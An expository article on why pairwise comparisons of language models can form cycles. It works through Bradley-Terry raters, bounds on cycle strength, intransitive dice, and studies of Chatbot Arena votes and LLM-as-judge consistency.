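Real raters probably make more mistakes when two answers are close. A Bradley-Terry rater prefers an answer of utility x to one of utility y with probability

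1 / (1 + e^(−b(x − y))),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and b measures how sharply the rater distinguishes between answers. At b = 0 every vote is a coin toss, and as b grows the rater approaches perfect accuracy.

We can also describe the same rater as adding a random error to each answer's utility and picking the answer with the higher total. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) proves that this gives exactly the Bradley-Terry formula if the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer upper tail. If the difference between the errors is normally distributed instead, we get a Thurstone model, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains.

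In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the size of the errors varies from prompt to prompt. Votes determine only the ratio of the utility gap to the error size, so doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling b.

A noisy rater therefore votes as a perfect rater would if noise were added to the utilities. Some of the guarantees still hold. Pomatto and colleagues show that adding independent noise preserves dominance. The symmetry argument also holds, because the difference between two independent errors from the same distribution is symmetric about zero. But adding noise doesn't give skewed distributions a common shape, so cycles are still possible.

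Applying the logistic formula to each of the nine pairs of answers and averaging gives these win rates for the three-model example:

| b | Chance of judging a one-unit gap correctly | A against B | B against C, and C against A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.491 | 0.513 | B, C, A |
| 0.92 | 71% | 0.500 | 0.528 | Threshold |
| 1 | 73% | 0.503 | 0.530 | Cycle |
| 2 | 88% | 0.531 | 0.544 | Cycle |
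| Perfect rater | 100% | 0.556 | 0.556 | Cycle |

B beats C and C beats A at every positive value of b. Those two win rates are always equal, because A and B are mirror images of each other around 5 and C is its own mirror image. When b is below about 0.92, B also beats A, so the ranking is consistent. Above that, A beats B, which creates a cycle. The cycle is very weak just above the threshold. At b = 1, it would take more than 100,000 votes to distinguish A's win rate against B from an even match with reasonable confidence.

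To see where the order B, C, A comes from, we can approximate the logistic curve for small b:

W(X, Y) ≈ ½ + (b/4) E[X − Y] − (b³/48) E[(X − Y)³].

The three averages are equal, so the middle term is zero and the last term depends on the difference between the models' third central moments. The third central moment is the average cubed deviation from the mean, and it measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is −12 for B, 0 for C and 12 for A. The model with the lower value wins, which gives the order B, C, A.

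The logistic curve flattens as utility gaps grow, so large gaps raise the win probability less than proportionally. This hurts A, whose strength is one excellent answer, and helps B, whose weakness is one terrible answer. The ranking is consistent, but it reflects skewness rather than average quality.

If average utilities differ and b is small enough, the middle term outweighs the last one, and the models rank in order of average utility. Pomatto and colleagues prove the related and stronger result that if X has a higher average than Y, there is independent noise that makes X dominate Y when added to both. The noise may have to be very large. For a bet that wins $12 or loses $10 with equal probability, they find that noise with a standard deviation of about $3,500 is enough to make taking the bet dominate declining it.

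At b = 1, every choice between two individual answers follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, yet the models still form a cycle. The formula gives each answer a score, but a model that mixes several answers doesn't behave like a single answer with the average score. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers whose Bradley-Terry scores are 0, log 9 and log 2. A model that gives the first answer two-thirds of the time and the second one-third has an average score of about 0.73. A model that always gives the third has a lower score, about 0.69, but beats the mixed model with probability 50/99, slightly more than half.

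Noise can also create a cycle where a perfect rater would find none. Suppose A, B and C answer as before half the time, and otherwise give excellent answers worth 100.03, 100.02 and 100.01 respectively. A perfect rater detects the small differences between the excellent answers, so A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.64 each, A beats C with probability 0.61, and the order is A, B, C. A Bradley-Terry rater with b = 2 can barely tell the excellent answers apart, so the result depends mainly on how the ordinary answers compare with each other. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability about 0.51.

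## How strong and how common can such cycles be?

In the three-model example, each model beats the next with probability 5/9, or about 0.56. Other utility distributions can raise these win rates, but when three models answer a single prompt, the lowest win rate in a cycle never exceeds 0.618. Longer cycles can be stronger, but their lowest win rate is always below 3/4.

### Why there is a limit

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each more often than not. If we draw one answer from each model and leave ties aside, at most two of those three wins can occur together, because all three would make A's answer better than itself. The three win rates therefore add up to at most 2, so the smallest is at most 2/3.

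That argument works even if the three answers depend on one another. Independence lowers the limit, which is easiest to see when C's answers all have the same utility. Let y be B's win rate against C, and z be C's win rate against A. Since C's utility is fixed and A and B draw independently, the probability that B's answer is above C's and A's is below C's is yz. Whenever both happen, B's answer is better than A's, so A's win rate against B is at most 1 − yz.

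Trybuła proved in 1961 that no other kind of cycle can do better. As Demler and Demler explain, for any three independent utility distributions we can find another three with win rates at least as high around the circle, in which one model is perfectly steady and the other two have only two possible answers each. This leads to an exact condition, which Vuksanovic and Hildebrand put in a simple form. If x, y and z are all above 1/2 and x is the smallest, three models can have them as the win rates of a cycle if and only if

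x + yz ≤ 1.

The three-model example is well within this limit, since 5/9 + 5/9 × 5/9 is about 0.86. The three portfolios described earlier reach it exactly, because 5/9 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 1.

### The strongest cycle of three models

If all three win rates equal w, the condition becomes w + w² ≤ 1. The largest solution is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, which is 1 divided by the golden ratio. These three models reach it:

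| Model | Usual answer | Other answer | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3, always | – | 3 |
| Usually good | 4, with probability 0.618 | 1, with probability 0.382 | 2.85 |
| Usually poor | 2, with probability 0.618 | 5, with probability 0.382 | 3.15 |

The usually good model beats the steady one whenever it gives 4, which happens with probability 0.618. The steady model beats the usually poor one whenever the usually poor model gives 2, which also happens with probability 0.618. The usually poor model loses to the usually good one only when it gives 2 and its opponent gives 4, which happens with probability 0.618² = 0.382, so it wins with probability 0.618 and completes the cycle.

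A model with a fixed number of equally likely answers can come close to these probabilities but can't match them exactly, because 0.618... is irrational. For example, if two models have 13 equally likely answers each and give their usual answer 8 times in 13, the weakest win rate in the cycle is 8/13, or about 0.615.

The three win rates don't have to be equal, but raising one lowers the limit on the others. If the usually good model gave its 4 with probability 0.99, it would beat the steady model 99% of the time, and the three models could still form a cycle. The other two win rates couldn't both exceed 1/1.99, or about 0.503.

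Two fairly high win rates can rule out a cycle among three models. If A beats B and B beats C, and the product of the two win rates is at least 1/2, C can't beat A. Win rates of 0.8 and 0.65 are enough, since their product is 0.52, and so are two win rates of 0.71. Demler and Demler suggest that clinical researchers check their results against thresholds of 0.62, 0.71 and 0.75 before assuming that a chain of comparisons is consistent.

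### Longer cycles

For a cycle of n models with independent answers, the highest value that all n win rates can reach together is

1 − 1 / (4 cos²(π/(n + 2))).

| Models in the cycle | Highest shared win rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.618 |
| 4 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.692 |
| 6 | 0.707 |
| 10 | 0.732 |
| More and more | approaches 0.75 |

Efron's dice reach the limit for a cycle of four. Trybuła (1965), in *On the paradox of n random variables*, gave the limit in implicit form. According to Rooney (2025), in *Winning Probabilities of Balanced and Nontransitive n-tuples of Dice*, Bogdanov found the formula in 2010 and Komisarski confirmed it in 2021 by a geometric method. Rooney proved that every fraction above 1/2, up to and including the limit, is the shared win rate of some cycle of n dice.

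The win rates in a cycle can't all exceed 3/4. The models' medians can't fall at every step around the cycle, so some model beats an opponent whose median is at least as high as its own. At least half the time, the first model gives an answer no better than its own median, and at least half the time, the second gives an answer no worse than its own. Because the draws are independent, both happen at least a quarter of the time, and in those cases the first model's answer is not the better one. Its win rate is therefore at most 3/4.

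Such cycles can be arbitrarily weak. In *Cycles and Symmetries of Non-Transitive Dice with Minimal and Uniform Winning Advantages*, Easlick (2026) constructed, for every n ≥ 9, a cycle of three n-sided dice in which each beats the next by the smallest possible margin.

### Ties and rating errors

These theorems assume that ties never occur, but a win rate counts a tie as half a win. We can break ties by adding to each answer's utility a random number smaller than any difference between unequal utilities. Unequal answers stay in the same order, and each of two tied answers comes out ahead half the time. The probability of an outright win therefore equals the original win rate, and the new utilities are still independent, so the same limits apply.

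The limits also apply to noisy raters such as a Bradley-Terry rater, whose errors act like independent noise added to the utilities.

### How often random models form a cycle

Mathematicians have studied how likely cycles are by generating dice at random. An n-sided die stands for a model with n equally likely answers.

Conrey and colleagues began with six-sided dice whose faces show numbers from 1 to 6 and add up to 21, like an ordinary die. There are 32 such dice, ignoring the order of the faces. Of the 4,960 sets of three, 2,333 have no tied pair, and 577 of those, or about 25%, form a cycle. Knowing that A beats B and B beats C therefore barely helps predict how A will do against C. In their simulations of larger dice, the share of all triples that formed a cycle rose from 19% with ten faces to 24% with fifty, as ties became rarer.

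They conjectured that the share approaches exactly 1/4 as the number of faces grows. *The Probability That a Random Triple of Dice Is Transitive* (Polymath, 2022) proved this for a closely related way of choosing the dice, in which each of the n faces shows a whole number from 1 to n, the faces total n(n + 1)/2, and every sequence of faces is equally likely. *The intransitive dice kernel* (Sah and Sawhney, 2023) then proved the original conjecture, in which every collection of faces is equally likely regardless of order.

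Small dice can form cycles too. *Exact probabilities for three and four dice in the balanced uniform model* (2023) gives the probability of a cycle as 307/1280, or about 24%, for three-sided dice with equal totals.

One quarter is also the highest share possible when we choose three models independently from any one population in which ties are negligible. Pick one of the three at random and ask whether it beats exactly one of the other two. In a cycle the answer is always yes. In a consistent ranking it is yes only for the middle model, so the probability is 1/3. A model that beats a share p of the population splits its two contests with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never above 1/2. If c is the share of triples that form a cycle, then

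c + (1 − c)/3 ≤ 1/2,

so c is at most 1/4. To reach that maximum, almost every model must beat about half of the others.

Larger groups are even less likely to have a consistent ranking. If coin tosses decided the six contests among four models, the chance of a consistent ranking would be 3/8, or 37.5%. Cornacchia and Hazła (2020), in *Intransitive dice tournament is not quasirandom*, proved that the chance is slightly higher for four large random dice with equal totals. It is about 39% in simulations, so most groups of four such dice contain a cycle.

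### Why most random dice are in a consistent order

The one-in-four result depends heavily on how we generate the dice. Conrey and colleagues also tried dice with faces from 1 to n and no condition on the total. Among 1,000 random triples of 50-sided dice, only three formed a cycle. *A Central Limit Theorem for Intransitive Dice* (Coelho, Franco and colleagues, 2023) proves that when all faces are independent draws from one distribution, the probability of a cycle tends to zero as the number of faces grows. This result holds for every continuous distribution and many discrete ones.

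Equal totals alone don't make cycles likely. In *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections*, Hazła, Mossel and colleagues (2018) studied dice with equal totals whose faces come from a continuous distribution other than the uniform, such as the normal. Under mild technical conditions, the probability of a cycle again tends to zero as the number of faces grows.

The same calculation explains all of these results. Treat the common distribution as a fixed opponent, and let a model's score, S, be its win rate against that opponent. As before, S is an average over the model's answers, in this case of F(u), the probability that a random draw from the common distribution is below u. For two models A and B with n answers each,

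W(A, B) = ½ + S(A) − S(B) + a remainder.

Without the remainder, S alone would rank the models. The remainder is usually small compared with the difference in scores. For independent faces, the difference in scores is typically of order 1/√n, while the remainder is of order 1/n. With 50 answers per model, they are about 0.06 and 0.006. The scores therefore determine the winner of nearly every contest, and the ranking is consistent.

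When the faces are uniform between 1 and n, F rises in a straight line, so dice with equal totals also have equal scores. These scores cancel, leaving only the remainder. For a typical die A, the remainder is about as likely to favour A as its opponent, so A beats about half of the other dice. By the argument about splitting two contests, a quarter of all triples therefore form a cycle.

For any other continuous distribution, F is curved, so two dice can have the same total but different values of S, and the one with the higher S almost always wins. Equal strength against the field is therefore the condition that matters, and equal average utility guarantees it only on a scale where F is a straight line.

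Conrey and colleagues' other simulations fit this explanation. In one, they kept the total at n(n + 1)/2 but allowed faces larger than n, which makes high values rarer than low ones. Only 13 of 1,000 triples of 20-sided dice then formed a cycle. In a third version, they drew uniform random numbers and rescaled each die to the required total. About 17% of the triples without ties formed a cycle, which is between the rates for the other two versions.

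When cycles appear among large random dice, they are very weak. Cornacchia and Hazła note that when n-sided dice have equal totals, a typical win rate differs from 1/2 by order 1/n. For dice with 50 uniform faces, the difference is usually less than one percentage point, and detecting it would take tens of thousands of votes.

### The 1.1% figure

Vuksanovic and Hildebrand measured how common cycles are by taking three random numbers between 0 and 1 as proposed win rates for A against B, B against C and C against A, with every triple equally likely. Independent utility distributions can produce about 63% of these triples. About 1.1% of all triples are achievable and form a cycle because all three win rates are above 1/2. Achievable cycles in the opposite direction account for another 1.1%.

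One triple in eight has all three win rates above 1/2, and so forms a cycle. Trybuła's condition rules out about 91% of these cycles.

This measures how restrictive the condition is, not how often real models will form cycles. Drawing the win rates uniformly makes 95% as likely as 51%, whereas real win rates depend on which models we compare. If we instead drew all three win rates uniformly between 0.382 and 0.618, every triple would be achievable, and a quarter of them would be cycles in one direction or the other. For models of very different quality, the share of cycles could be close to zero.

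### From dice to language models

The one-in-four figure isn't a forecast for language models either. Random dice of this kind are large samples from a single distribution, so they become more alike as the number of faces grows. Language models differ in size, training and skill, and those differences usually give one of them a clear advantage. Requiring the dice to have equal totals removes that kind of advantage.

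The dice results suggest looking for cycles among competitors that are close in overall strength, as successive versions of one model might be. Hazła and colleagues found a similar pattern in elections. When many voters each rank three candidates at random, the majority preferences form a cycle about 8.8% of the time, but this rises to 25% among elections in which all three contests are nearly tied.

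A noticeable cycle also requires the models' utility distributions to have clearly different shapes. The strongest cycle combines a steady model, a model that is usually good but sometimes fails badly, and a model that is usually poor but occasionally excellent. Models with similar patterns of success and failure can form only weak cycles, if any.

On a single prompt, at least two of the three win rates in a cycle are below 0.71, and at least one is no higher than 0.618, which corresponds to an Elo lead of 84 points. The limit of 0.618 rises to 2/3 when we average over many prompts, as the next section explains. A cycle can therefore upset the order of models that are close together on a leaderboard, but the three models in a cycle can't each beat the next by a wide margin.

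Weak cycles are also hard to distinguish from chance. Demler and Demler found one when they compared survival times across the four arms of a clinical trial of 25,871 people. The win rates around the cycle were 0.5001, 0.5026, 0.5085 and 0.5057. With about 6,470 people in each arm, each win rate has a standard error of at least 0.005, so all four differences from 1/2 could easily be due to chance.

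## Do comparisons of language models show cycles, and what causes them?

Published comparisons of language models do contain cycles, but few of them are cycles between whole models. A cycle in a table of win rates also doesn't show that random sampling caused it. There are four possible causes:

- The models draw their answers at random, and their utility distributions on a single prompt form a cycle, as in the three-model example.
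- Different models give the best answer on different prompts.
- Raters disagree about which answers are better.
- A judge contradicts itself, preferring A's answer to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's.

Sampling and differences between prompts can produce a cycle even when every rater uses the same utilities. In a small test, chance can also produce an apparent cycle when none of the four causes is present.

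### Different winners on different prompts

The nine utilities of the three-model example can also describe models that never vary their answers. Suppose there are three equally common prompts, and each model always gives the same answer to each one:

| | A's answer | B's answer | C's answer | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt 1** | 2 | 1 | 3 | C, A, B |
| **Prompt 2** | 4 | 6 | 5 | B, C, A |
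| **Prompt 3** | 9 | 8 | 7 | A, B, C |

A beats B on prompts 1 and 3, B beats C on prompts 2 and 3, and C beats A on prompts 1 and 2, so each model has a win rate of 2/3 against the next one in the cycle. Nothing is random, and a single utility scores all nine answers. This is Condorcet's voting paradox with prompts as the voters.

The win rates are higher than the 5/9 calculated earlier from the same numbers, because each answer is now compared only with answers to the same prompt. Only three of the nine possible pairings of A's and B's answers occur, and A wins two of them.

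No cycle of this kind can be stronger. On any one prompt, the three answers have a consistent order, so at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" can be true. If some answers tie, counting each tie as half a win gives a total of 1½. Averaging over all the prompts gives

W(A, B) + W(B, C) + W(C, A) ≤ 2,

so the smallest of the three win rates is at most 2/3. The limit still applies if the models also sample their answers, because every combination of sampled answers has a consistent order too.

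The same argument works for longer cycles. In a cycle of n models, at least one model fails to beat the next on each prompt, so the lowest win rate in the cycle is at most 1 − 1/n. For four models this limit is 3/4, compared with 2/3 for independent sampling on a single prompt.

### Raters who disagree

If we replace the three prompts in the table with three people who each score the same three answers, we get the familiar voting cycle. Each person's ranking is inconsistent with at least one link in the cycle, so the limit is again 2/3.

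Criteria can take the place of people. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treated each metric in a benchmark as a voter. They used HELM MMLU, which covers 23 language models and exam questions in 57 subjects. In formal logic, three of the metrics rank three models differently:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
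| **Time in seconds** | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| **Length in bytes** | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched many sets of three metrics, so the result shows that such cycles are easy to find, but not that a typical choice of metrics produces one.

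They also tested whether the rankings were single-peaked, because majority voting over single-peaked rankings never produces a cycle. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged in a line so that every ranking has one favourite and places models lower the further they are from it on either side. For example, rankings are single-peaked if each voter has an ideal model size and likes models less as they get larger or smaller than that. Of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tried, 1,426 gave single-peaked rankings in all 57 subjects.

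### A judge that contradicts itself

The limit of 2/3 assumes that each rater has a consistent ranking of the answers. A judge that prefers A's answer to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's has no such ranking. If it had these preferences on every prompt, each model would have a win rate of 1 against the next.

Some contradictions come only from noise. Suppose three answers have utilities 2, 1 and 0, and a Bradley-Terry rater with b = 1 compares each pair once. The rater's probabilities are consistent, since the better answer is always more likely to win. But the three verdicts form a cycle about 13% of the time, because random errors can reverse verdicts. Repeating each comparison many times and taking the majority would remove these cycles.

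Other contradictions would remain even if the judge repeated the comparisons. A judge might consider several criteria and choose whichever answer is better on most of them. With the accuracy, time and length figures above, that rule would produce a cycle every time.

Language models used as judges also have position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. If a judge favours the first answer, and the prompts put A before B, B before C and C before A, position bias alone can produce a cycle. Researchers often run each comparison in both orders and average the results.

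### Telling the causes apart

Each cause calls for a different test:

| Cause | How to isolate it | Highest win rate that all three models can share |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling on one prompt | Keep the prompt fixed, draw many answers from each model and use a consistent judge | 0.618 |
| Different winners on different prompts | Keep one answer per model fixed on each prompt and use a consistent judge | 2/3 |
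| Raters who disagree | Keep the prompt and answers fixed and have every rater compare all three pairs | 2/3 |
| A judge that contradicts itself | Keep the prompt, answers and judge fixed and repeat each comparison | 1 |

Sometimes we can rule out a cause from the win rates alone. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a win rate of 0.65. Independent sampling on one prompt can't produce these rates, because 0.65 + 0.65² is about 1.07 and the condition from the previous section requires at most 1. Differences between prompts could be the cause, because the rates add up to 1.95, which is below 2. For example, 95% of prompts could be split equally between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and the other 5% between the three reversed rankings.

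Three win rates of 0.7 around a cycle would add up to 2.1, which exceeds the limit of 2. If they are accurate, either the judge's verdicts are inconsistent or the mix of prompts or raters differed between pairs, because the limit applies only when the mix is the same for all three pairs.

A cycle at 5/9 is compatible with every cause, so we can't identify its cause from the win rates alone. Many evaluations store just one answer per model and prompt, so we can't separate the effect of sampling from the effect of differences between prompts. The stored answers to each prompt form a single ranking, as they would if the models were deterministic, and we can't tell whether a second set of answers would have the same ranking.

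If we collect several answers from each model to each prompt, we can calculate the win rates on each prompt separately. If sampling is the cause, the cycle will appear within individual prompts. If differences between prompts are the cause, each prompt will show a consistent order, and the cycle will appear only in the average over prompts.

Setting the temperature to zero is an easier check. The models' answers then hardly vary, so a cycle that remains must have a cause other than random variation in the answers. A cycle that disappears is harder to interpret, because the new temperature also changes which answers each model gives and could alter the ranking on some prompts.

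### Cycles that arise by chance

Suppose three models are equal, so every true win rate is 1/2, and we compare each pair in a separate test that doesn't end in a draw. The three tests together have eight equally likely outcomes, and two of those are cycles, one in each direction, so the models appear to form a cycle 1/4 of the time. Longer tests don't reduce this risk, because one model in each pair will still finish slightly ahead.

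The risk of a cycle is lower when all three comparisons use the same answers and a consistent judge. Each prompt then gives one complete ranking of the three models, and if the models are equal, all six rankings are equally likely. With many prompts, the chance of a cycle is about 8.8%, the same as in a three-candidate election with many voters who rank the candidates at random.

A real cycle may also be hard to detect. With N independent comparisons and no ties, the standard error of a win rate near 1/2 is about 0.5/√N. A conventional 95% test requires the observed rate to be at least 1.96 standard errors from 1/2. For a win rate of 5/9, which is 0.056 above 1/2, that takes

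N = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.056)² ≈ 310

comparisons per pair. Even then, a true win rate of 5/9 would pass the test only about half the time, since the observed rate is about as likely to fall below the true one as above it. All three pairs in a cycle would pass only about one time in eight. For an 80% chance of success with a single pair, we would need about 640 comparisons.

Searching a large table of win rates increases the chance of finding a false cycle. A leaderboard of 20 models contains 1,140 sets of three, and any set of nearly equal models may form a cycle by chance.

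### Human votes

In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) report a cycle in Chatbot Arena's votes on tasks involving images. Gemini 2.0 Flash beats Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beats Gemini 2.0 Flash. The cycle doesn't affect first place, because Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beats every other model in their table. Gharat and colleagues consider violations of transitivity quite common in real preference data. They tested several structural conditions, and the only one that held in every dataset was that a single model beats all the others.

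The direction of the three win rates alone doesn't rule out chance. A win rate slightly above 1/2 is weak evidence unless it comes from at least several hundred votes. The cause is also uncertain. Arena's visitors write their own prompts and judge the answers, and the sampled answers, prompts and raters all change from vote to vote. Different pairs of models may also face different mixes of prompts and raters.

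In a much larger analysis, *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found little sign that cycles matter in Arena's text comparisons. They studied 1.8 million votes on 129 language models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They compared ordinary rankings, which give each language model one score, with statistical models that give each one several numbers and so allow intransitive win rates. The more flexible models predicted new votes hardly any better. If strong cycles were common, allowing for them should have improved the predictions.

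The main analysis had a reasonable amount of data, covering 2,650 pairs of models with an average of about 430 non-tied votes per pair. A few weak cycles could still exist, because accounting for them might not noticeably improve predictions across the whole dataset.

Bakshi and colleagues did find that the Bradley-Terry formula underestimates how one-sided votes between related models are. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, although their results against the same other models implied 60.3%. The researchers captured this pattern by multiplying the difference in scores:

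log-odds that i beats j = k × (score of i − score of j).

They set k at 1 for unrelated models and estimated it at 1.12 for models from the same lab, 1.26 for different sizes from the same generation and 1.37 for different versions of the same model. With k = 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. They attribute the higher values to near-copies sharing most of their features, so that the few differences between them decide the vote.

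This effect can't create a cycle. Because k is always positive, the model with the higher score still wins more than half the time. The Bradley-Terry formula can therefore give many win rates that are too high or too low even when the models have a consistent order.

The researchers found a similar but weaker pattern in a newer release of 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. That release averages about 98 votes per pair, less than a third of the 310 needed to distinguish 5/9 from 1/2, so it is too small to reveal most cycles as strong as the one in the three-model example.

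### Fixed answers and a language model as judge

Stored answers allow a more direct test of whether a judge contradicts itself. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used AlpacaEval's 805 instructions and stored answers from 20 models. The judges were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, now several generations old. For each pair of answers, the judge gave a probability that one was better. The researchers queried the judge twice with the answers in each order and averaged the results.

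They treated a probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. An instruction counted as intransitive if the three comparisons formed a cycle or if a tie made them inconsistent, for example when A beat B, B beat C, but A tied with C. They tested four sets of three models, and also repeated the count without the tie range, so that any probability above 1/2 was a win:

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
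|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent on the three models in the last row, which are the closest in strength. Ties account for most of the violations in every row. Strict cycles occurred on fewer than 3% of instructions, compared with 25% for a judge that tossed a coin for each comparison.

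These percentages reflect only contradictions among the judge's own verdicts. The three answers to each instruction were fixed and the same judge compared every pair, so random sampling by the competing models and differences between prompts or raters could not have caused a cycle within a single instruction.

Position bias played a large part. On more than 96% of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one of its three preferences when the answers swapped places. Averaging the two orders then gave many probabilities close to 1/2, which explains why GPT-3.5-Turbo had so many ties.

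When GPT-4-Turbo judged the three closest models, its three preferences were intransitive on only 1 of the 217 instructions where the order of the answers didn't affect any of them, and on 67 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias and the judge's own reasoning both contribute to intransitivity. But order probably matters most when two answers are close in quality, so these counts don't show how much of the intransitivity position bias causes by itself.

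Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason step by step before choosing made it less sensitive to order, but raised the number of intransitive instructions from 68 to 153. Giving it a checklist without asking for reasoning lowered the number slightly, to 64.

A judge can produce few cycles and still judge badly. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo produced few strict cycles because other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, determined its choices. A judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly transitive, even if its choices were bad.

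When the researchers balanced the order of the answers and averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, they found no cycle among the 20 models. When they kept only one judgment per comparison, with the answers in a random order, Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Since balancing the order removed this cycle, it probably came from the judging procedure and not from the models.

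The balanced results still departed from the Bradley-Terry formula. GPT-4-Turbo had a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o had one of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. Under the formula, GPT-4-Turbo should also have a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus, but it had 0.72. The researchers call this "soft" non-transitivity, although the three win rates are compatible with a consistent ranking. They recommend replacing the single baseline with a round robin, which the next section discusses.

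The 20 models' win rates against AlpacaEval's usual baseline ranged from 5.8% to 57.5%, so many sets of three had an obvious order. The absence of a cycle is therefore weaker evidence about models that are close in strength.

### Close pairs and ties

Newer judges also have most trouble with close pairs. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested six of them: GPT-5.4 nano and mini, two Ministral 3 models and two Gemma 3 models. The judges compared texts written by people, not answers from language models. The texts came from two collections, one of 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding and one of 200 student essays with human grades. The researchers used these human ratings to separate close pairs from easy ones.

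Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. On the school texts, GPT-5.4 mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter.

The share of strict cycles was 0.0% for every judge on both collections. The most common violation was a set of three texts in which A tied with B and B with C, but A and C did not tie. This happened in 3.6% to 29.3% of sets, depending on the judge and collection.

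Brocai and Becker point out that such a result can be reasonable. Suppose a judge can't detect a difference in utility smaller than 1.5. It will call a tie between answers worth 1 and 2, and between answers worth 2 and 3, but prefer the answer worth 3 to the one worth 1. A single fixed utility explains all three verdicts, so counting them as intransitive, as Xu and colleagues also did, makes the judge look more contradictory than it is.

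Intransitivity also poorly predicted how well a judge ranked the texts. On the school texts, Gemma 3 4B had this kind of violation in 27.2% of sets and GPT-5.4 nano in 9.9%, yet their rankings correlated about equally with the human one (0.68 and 0.69). Consistency on the quarter of pairs furthest apart predicted ranking quality much better. With only 12 combinations of judge and collection, the study could have missed a moderate relationship between intransitivity and ranking quality.

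Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, studied judges that had to choose a winner from every pair. Their three judges were small versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The judges ranked homeless households by their need for housing and emergency patients by urgency. To count cycles, the researchers used a formula that Kendall and Smith introduced for testing human judges. If there are n items and item i wins against sᵢ others, the number of cycles of three is

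n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

The first term counts every set of three items. The sum counts the sets in which one item beats both of the others, which is true of every set without a cycle. In the Arena example, Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beats all three models in the cycle, and each of those three beats one of the others. The four models therefore have 3, 1, 1 and 1 wins, and the formula gives 4 − 3 = 1 cycle.

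The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of the number of cycles to the maximum possible number. It is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. For 20 items, at most 330 of the 1,140 sets of three can be cycles.

Among the judges, Llama contradicted itself least, with the highest coefficient of consistency on all four datasets. But Qwen's rankings agreed best from one run to the next on all four, even though its coefficient was the lowest on three. Checking whether a judge's rankings are repeatable therefore requires running the test again, not just counting cycles in one run.

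Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of sets with a cycle stayed roughly constant as they included more items. This isn't evidence against the Bradley-Terry model, because they chose their smaller groups at random from a larger one, which leaves the expected share unchanged for any judge. In a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced items, the share falls because adding items at the ends of the scale creates many easy comparisons.

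### Rewording prompts and resampling answers

Changing a prompt's wording can change which models appear to form a cycle. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) took the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models, and used GPT-5.2 to write four paraphrases of each, for a total of 400 prompts. Two judges, GPT-5 and M-Prometheus-14B, compared 20 models' answers to every prompt, covering all 190 pairs of models. The researchers counted the cycles of three and four models on each prompt, including cycles with some ties.

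Prompts with more cycles tended to give rankings that were further from Arena's. In each of the benchmark's eight categories, the researchers kept the 25 of 50 prompts with the fewest cycles and ranked the models using samples of 20 from those. On a scale from 0 (identical to Arena's ranking) to 1 (reversed), this filtering reduced the average distance from 0.068 to 0.056 with GPT-5 as judge and from 0.083 to 0.070 with M-Prometheus. It helped in five of the eight categories for each judge.

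These cycles, like those Xu and colleagues found, come from the judge, because each count used one fixed answer per model. Position bias may explain some of GPT-5's cycles, since GPT-5 compared each pair only once. M-Prometheus compared each pair in both orders and scored the answers separately if the two verdicts disagreed.

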